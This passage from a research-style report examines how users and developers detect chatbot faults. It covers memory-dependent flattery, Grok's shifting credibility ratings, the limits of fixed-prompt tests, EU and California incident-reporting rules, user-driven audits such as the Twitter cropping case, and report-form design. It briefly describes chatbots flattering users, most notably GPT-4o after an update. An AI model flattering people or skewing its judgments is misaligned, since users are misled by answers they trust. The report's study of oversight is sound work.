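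An undocumented change to Grok was more troubling. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of a statement that used evolutionary ideas to support ethnic nationalism. In late October and early November 2025, the web version of Grok 4 gave scores between 10 and 92, with an average of 33.2. About a week later, its average was 71.0 and the scores hardly varied. Because the earlier scores ranged so widely, a user who asked once before the change and once after could have received similar scores.

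The results also depended on how the researchers accessed Grok. Through the API, which other companies' software uses to call a model, Grok's average score was 24.8 both before and after the change, so a tester who used only the API would have missed it. The gap was reversed in February 2026, when a newer Grok model averaged 75.0 through the API, while the web version usually answered 0. Tests therefore need to use the product that the public uses.

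### What fixed-prompt tests miss

Fixed-prompt tests detect only the faults that their questions trigger. Scarso and colleagues also asked about a well-established evolutionary claim and a discredited one, and every model's ratings of the two were roughly accurate. A test with only those two questions would have found nothing wrong with Grok. Tests that compare a system with an earlier version also can't detect a bias that was there from the start, and they may miss faults that appear only under special conditions, such as the Claude Code bug that occurred only after an hour of inactivity.

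Vasilyev ran every test in a new temporary chat so that the effects of earlier conversations could not be mistaken for a change in the system. This was sensible, but it excludes any fault that appears only when the chatbot has a user's memory loaded, which is the most important gap for the personalization hypothesis. If an update made a model rely too heavily on notes such as "User responds well to encouragement", people with such notes in their accounts would get more flattery, but the model might answer exactly as before in a temporary chat.

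Users are also especially likely to mistake this fault for harmless personalization, because their stored history does contribute to it. Tests and user reports therefore miss the same fault, so a clean test result doesn't make up for a lack of reports.

| Fault | User reports | Fixed-prompt tests in a fresh chat |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious, unpleasant change for many users | Usually fast | Can find it if the questions trigger it |
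| Slight change for everyone | Slow, and easily lost among baseline complaints | Can find it with enough answers |
| Flattery of everyone | Few complaints if it is mild, and often approval | Can find it if the questions invite flattery |
| Fault that needs stored memory | Easy to mistake for harmless personalization | Miss it |
| Bias present from the start | Depend on users recognizing it without an earlier version to compare | Find no change |

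Testers could close part of the memory gap with accounts that have fixed, invented histories. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority has similarly used avatars that pose as children to see which advertisements a child would receive. For a chatbot, testers would ask the same questions from, say, 50 accounts with different stored profiles and one with none. If an update changed the answers only in accounts with memory, the fault would have to involve how the product uses that memory. Fifty profiles would cover only a small part of the variety in real users' histories, and testers would have to keep the test conversations from adding new memories.

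### Whose reports start a legal process

Under the EU's AI Act, the main incident processes start with reports from companies. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

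Dai and colleagues identify Articles 85 and 87 of the EU AI Act as the parts that deal with individual reports. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national authority if they have grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act, and Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower protections. A user who has only noticed that a chatbot seems different would have trouble turning that into a claim that someone broke the law.

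California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to let members of the public report critical safety incidents. Developers must report these incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them, or sooner if there is an imminent danger to life. But the term covers only extreme events, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, so ordinary flattery or biased shopping advice would not qualify.

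Under both laws, a company's deadline starts when it becomes aware of an incident or discovers it. If the company dismisses early reports as baseline complaints, it may not consider itself aware of an incident, so the recognition delay can pass before the deadline starts.

Developers and overseers also have to look for patterns across the reports they receive. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from insights from the database. The US vaccine reporting system, by contrast, compares how often people report each side effect with a baseline rate. Dai and colleagues know of no comparable public system in mainstream use for AI.

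### What silence from users shows

A lack of complaints is good evidence against a fault that would have provoked many of them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that an update has introduced a fault. If the fault would be blatant, with a 95% chance of causing a clear rise in complaints within a month, a quiet month reduces the probability of a fault to about 0.6%. If it would be subtle or pleasant, with only a 10% chance of causing such a rise, the probability falls only to 9%, however many people use the product.

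In the report-count model, with 400 baseline complaints a day and a standard deviation of 20, a fault has to add about 11 reports a day to reach the threshold within 30 days. If one in 1,000 exposed people reports a fault, one that reaches fewer than about 11,000 people a day will usually go undetected for that long. If most exposed people attribute the fault to personalization and only one in 10,000 reports it, it could reach about 110,000 people a day, or 11% of all users, and still go undetected.

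The developer also can't tell from a lack of reports at which step reporting stopped. To find out, the developer has to look for the fault directly, including in accounts with memory switched on, and ask users who have not complained what they have noticed.

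## What helps users recognize a fault and report it sooner?

Comparing output with strangers can help users recognize a fault even when they firmly believe the output is personalized, as in the earlier worked example. Users have sometimes organized such comparisons themselves. Researchers call this everyday auditing, in which ordinary users find and test harmful system behavior during normal use.

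### How users tested Twitter's photo cropping

Twitter used to crop photos automatically to make previews of a uniform size. In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) describe how users came to suspect that the software favored lighter faces.

1. On September 18, 2020, a PhD student named Colin Madland noticed that the preview of a photo of himself and a Black colleague always seemed to show Madland, even after he flipped the picture.
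2. Other users designed a cleaner test. They placed Barack Obama and Senator Mitch McConnell far apart in one tall image, so that the preview had room for only one face. It showed McConnell whichever man was on top.
3. Some users suggested other causes, such as contrast, glasses or a smile. One proposed lightening Obama's face and darkening McConnell's to see whether the result changed.
4. The discussion peaked three days after Madland's post, with 3,378 tweets in a day. Twitter apologized, and in May 2021 it stopped using the algorithm.

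Anyone could repeat the test with the same picture, and nobody had reason to think their own history affected the crop, whereas chatbot users rarely have either advantage.

The Apple Card, a credit card from Apple and Goldman Sachs, is a closer parallel because each applicant's credit limit depended on their own finances. Strangers would have learned little by comparing their limits, but married couples could make a better comparison. On November 7, 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson reported that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples told similar stories. New York's financial regulator announced an investigation two days later, but eventually found no illegal discrimination. Comparing results with a similar person can justify an investigation even if it doesn't establish the cause.

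### Few people test, and many spread the word

Li and colleagues analyzed 17,984 tweets about these two cases and two others. ImageNet Roulette was an art project that labeled people's photos, often offensively, to expose bias in a set of training images. Portrait AI was an app that turned photos into old-fashioned paintings and often made people of color look white. The researchers sorted 1,800 tweets by hand and trained software to sort the rest.

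| What the tweet did | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an explanation or a test | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Gave evidence | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Spread information | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Added social or technical context | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Reacted emotionally | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

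People can help expose a fault without working out its cause. Most participants in these cases posted only once, and few tried to explain the behavior. Based on the percentages, about 640 tweets in the Twitter case included an explanation or test, compared with fewer than ten in each of the other cases.

Portrait AI had the highest share of evidence but the weakest response. Its developer added an apology to the app's description but had not fixed the problem when Li and colleagues wrote. Many users had posted their portraits without meaning to test anything. They also used their own faces, so their results were harder to compare than the many crops of the same two politicians. The case attracted little press coverage and no attention from celebrities. All four cases were visible enough for researchers to find, so these cases can't show how often users post a comparison that nobody notices.

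### Looking for bias alone and in groups

In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) asked 23 people to look for harmful bias in Google Images, then record any they came across online over 14 days. Participants received $5 per report, up to $30. They sent 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and the rest from deliberate searches. Fourteen participants used comparisons to interpret results, for example searching for "bad neighborhood" after "good neighborhood".

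Eight participants thought the algorithm targeted individual users, and others blamed their own searches. One assumed they would have found more varied pictures if they had looked for longer. But expecting personalization helped some people notice a problem. One participant reported an advertisement for celebrity news because they followed no celebrities on Twitter, so the advertisement did not fit their specific idea of what a personalized feed should contain.

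The researchers then had small groups discuss some of the reports. According to one report, YouTube kept recommending videos by or for men to a user who had searched for beginners' game design. The group wanted to know whether this user had personalized ads switched on, had used incognito mode, or often searched for such videos. The answers would have helped show whether the cause was personalization or a bias that affected everyone, but the report did not include them.

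DeVos and colleagues told participants to look for bias and paid them for finding it, so the study doesn't show how many people would report a fault unprompted. Some participants also concluded, on little or no evidence, that they had found the bias they expected.

### What developers do with users' findings

For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2023), Deng, Shen and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies who had involved users in testing AI products. Seven described trouble turning users' reports into something their teams could act on.

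The most useful report may come from the person who disagrees with everyone else. Companies that pay people to label data often discard such answers as errors, but one practitioner explained that in a search for harmful behavior, "auditor number 39" may be the only person to have found the problem. A fault that appears only with certain stored memories would produce the same kind of lone report, and a majority vote would hide it.

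Managers also wanted numbers. When one practitioner could offer only "a complex story", a product manager called it "distracting and counterproductive". Another practitioner said their company would prioritize a concern from a large group at a major research institute over the same concern from one community college user. Yet users' own words could persuade colleagues who had ignored charts, so several practitioners collected quotes.

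### Tools that help users search

*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents a way for people without technical training to examine a whole system. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reports that lay users used the resulting tool to examine Perspective API, which rates how toxic a text is, and found the problems that experts already knew about and others that nobody had flagged.

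Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *WeAudit*, a tool that shows images from different prompts side by side, provides a structured report, and lets other users discuss and check each finding. Forty-five people used it over three weeks to examine the image generator Stable Diffusion. The tool helped them notice biases they might have overlooked, and industry practitioners considered the reports useful. The researchers evaluated the tool as a whole, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the side-by-side comparisons.

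AI can also help users search for faults. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people test a shopping assistant with and without AI agents that suggested tests, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. The agents raised the average success rate of attempts to make the assistant fail from 4.0% to 14.2%. But participants often accepted the agents' judgments and drafts with little change. If a developer added such agents to its reporting form, many users might submit the same AI-written explanation, and the developer could mistake the agents' guess for widespread agreement among users.

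Like the participants in the DeVos study, the people who tried these tools were looking for harm, so we can infer little from their results about how soon someone planning dinner or writing an email would suspect a fault.

### Comparisons that one user can make

A user can also run comparisons alone. If a chatbot praises a business plan that loses money on every sale, the user can repeat the question word for word under different conditions.

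| Where the user asks again | What this removes | If the praise stops | If the praise continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new conversation with memory on | The text of the earlier conversation | That text may have caused the praise | Stored memory and a general fault both remain possible |
| A new conversation with memory and custom instructions off | Stored notes and standing requests | These probably contributed | The praise does not depend on them |
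| A new account | Other account settings, and any trial group the account belongs to | Something about the old account probably matters | Other people are probably affected |
| Another company's chatbot | The original model and the user's stored data | Either could be the cause | The question may invite praise, or both models may flatter |

To see whether the chatbot has changed over time, the user still needs an older reply to compare with.

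Each result is also uncertain because replies vary by chance. Suppose the chatbot praises bad plans in 60% of its replies when memory is on. With memory off, the rate will stay at 60% if the fault is general, but fall to 10% if a stored note is the cause. A user might try a bad plan once with memory off and blame a general fault only if the chatbot praises it. That user will miss a general fault 40% of the time, and will wrongly suspect one 10% of the time when a stored note is the cause.

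With ten replies, the two error rates fall to about 5% and 1% if the user concludes that the fault is general only when at least four contain praise. Each attempt needs a new conversation, because otherwise the earlier replies become part of the prompt. Ten people could also contribute one reply each, as long as they all switch memory off and send the same message.

The memory-off test can mislead users when an update makes the product rely too heavily on stored notes. The praise will stop when the user switches memory off, so the user may decide that it was only personalization and delete the note, although the update has affected everyone with similar notes. The problem is therefore still worth reporting when the test points to memory.

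No trial seems to have tested whether making these comparisons easier leads people to report faults sooner. The closest evidence is Yun and colleagues' study of companion chatbots, in which excerpts from strangers' conversations led participants to question what they had taken for personalization.

### Announcing updates

An update notice gives users another possible cause for odd behavior and a date to compare it with. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether such notices speed up reporting, and the incidents described earlier are mixed evidence. Users blamed GPT-5 for changes after OpenAI had announced it, but they also complained about GPT-4o's flattery within three days of an update that OpenAI had not proactively announced. Users may not need a notice to recognize obvious faults, but notices would probably matter more for slight changes, which users could otherwise attribute to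 themselves.

Notices also help more when they are specific. A user who reads "Replies will be shorter, and nothing else should change" can recognize that extra flattery was not intended, whereas "We have improved the model" could explain almost any change. However, even a specific notice can only describe what the developer intended. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle, so an honest notice would not have mentioned flattery.

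Notices could also cause false alarms. In the earlier model of the report count, a developer normally receives 400 complaints a day and a fault adds 20. If an update notice leads another 40 people a day to blame the update for ordinary variation and complain, a harmless update will add twice as many complaints as the fault would.

A developer could reduce this problem by telling everyone that an update will arrive over the next two weeks, then giving it to a random half of users first. Both halves would have read the same notice, so false alarms should be about equally common in each. Extra complaints from the half with the new version would then be evidence of a fault in the update. However, fewer people would use the new version at first, so a rare fault might take longer to show up.

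### Showing which stored facts went into a reply

A chatbot could list the stored notes it added to the prompt for each reply. This might help users check whether personalization plausibly explains a fault, but no trial seems to have measured its effect on fault reports.

The earlier worked example shows how such a list could help or mislead. After one odd reply, the believer thought the cause was 73% likely to be personalization, 21% a fault and 6% chance. If an accurate list shows that the reply used no personal information, the believer can rule out personalization, and their estimate of the probability of a fault rises to 76%.

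Now suppose the display lists the note "User responds well to encouragement". The believer concludes that personalization would produce such praise 80% of the time, rather than 20%, so the probability of a fault falls from 21% to about 7%. But the product may have included the same note in every reply for months, and a new fault may be causing the praise. In that case, the list would be accurate but would still point the user toward the wrong cause.

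A display beside every reply could make every oddity look like a result of personalization. People may also draw broader conclusions from the display, as Facebook users did when they learned about the feed's filter and began trying to steer it. A button that produces several replies without the stored notes would be more informative, because the user could see whether the notes make a difference.

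### A warning that reduced persuasion

Teaching people about AI in general is another option. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning in two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that language models can make unintentional mistakes, that people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue.

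Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second. The researchers instructed the models to change participants' views and compared how far those views moved with and without the warning. Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The average reduction was 2.06 points on a 100-point scale.

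In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the model would argue for. The added detail worked no better than the general warning alone. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI, which fell by an estimated 0.83 points out of 100.

This result is more encouraging than the autocomplete experiment, where warnings made no difference to attitudes. But Orchinik and Rand report effects only on persuasion and trust, not on whether people detected the manipulation or would have reported it. A person can resist an argument by discounting everything a chatbot writes, without noticing anything wrong with a particular reply. Every participant talked to a model instructed to persuade, so the experiments can't show whether the warning would cause false alarms about an honest one.

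The warning did not mention personalization or updates. A version aimed at how users explain changes in a chatbot's behavior might tell them that such a change can affect everyone, even when it seems personal. Researchers would need to test this version separately, giving some participants a faulty chatbot and others a normal one.

### What a report form should collect

Deng, Shen and colleagues worked with practitioners on a template for user reports. It covers how to reproduce the problem, whether it persists, how often people have reported it, and whether similar problems occur in other products. In the template, experts who have reviewed the evidence judge whether the algorithm likely caused the problem, so users don't need to know the cause before reporting it.

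For faults that users might mistake for personalization, a form could address each of the five steps from fault to correction.

| Step | What to collect | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | What the user was doing, including any long pause beforehand | The developer can look for other sessions with the same conditions, such as the idle sessions in Claude Code |
| Noticing | What seemed odd, what the user expected, and an earlier reply if they have one | Users can describe a vague change, and the developer can compare it with past behavior |
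| Attribution | An optional guess at the cause, and the results of any test with memory off | "It may be because of me" becomes part of the report instead of a reason not to send it |
| Reporting | The time, model version and memory settings, which the product fills in automatically | Users have less to find and type |
| Recognition | The exact prompt and replies, the date the problem began, and how often it recurs | The developer can reproduce the fault and compare its start with recent updates |

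The reporting form has to be easy to reach. A participant in the study by DeVos and colleagues asked, "Who do I write to, to make this complaint?"

Accepting uncertain reports will bring in more noise. DeVos and colleagues encouraged participants to send cases they were unsure about, and only 84 of the 160 reports included any evidence or suggestion that an algorithm was involved. With separate fields for what users observed and what they think caused it, a developer could group similar observations even when users explain them differently. The developer could also check whether a problem occurs mainly in accounts with memory on.

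Some of the most useful details in a report are private. Stored notes may mention illnesses or family problems, so the form should show users what it will attach and let them remove it. It should also record that something was removed, because the developer may otherwise fail to reproduce the fault and conclude that it does not exist.

Users also need a reason to report again. Another participant in the DeVos study said of reporting harmful posts on Facebook and Instagram that "it still doesn't go anywhere". A developer could reply to tell the user what it found and whether others had described the same behavior. If others had, a user who suspected that their own history had caused the behavior would learn that they were not the only one to see it.
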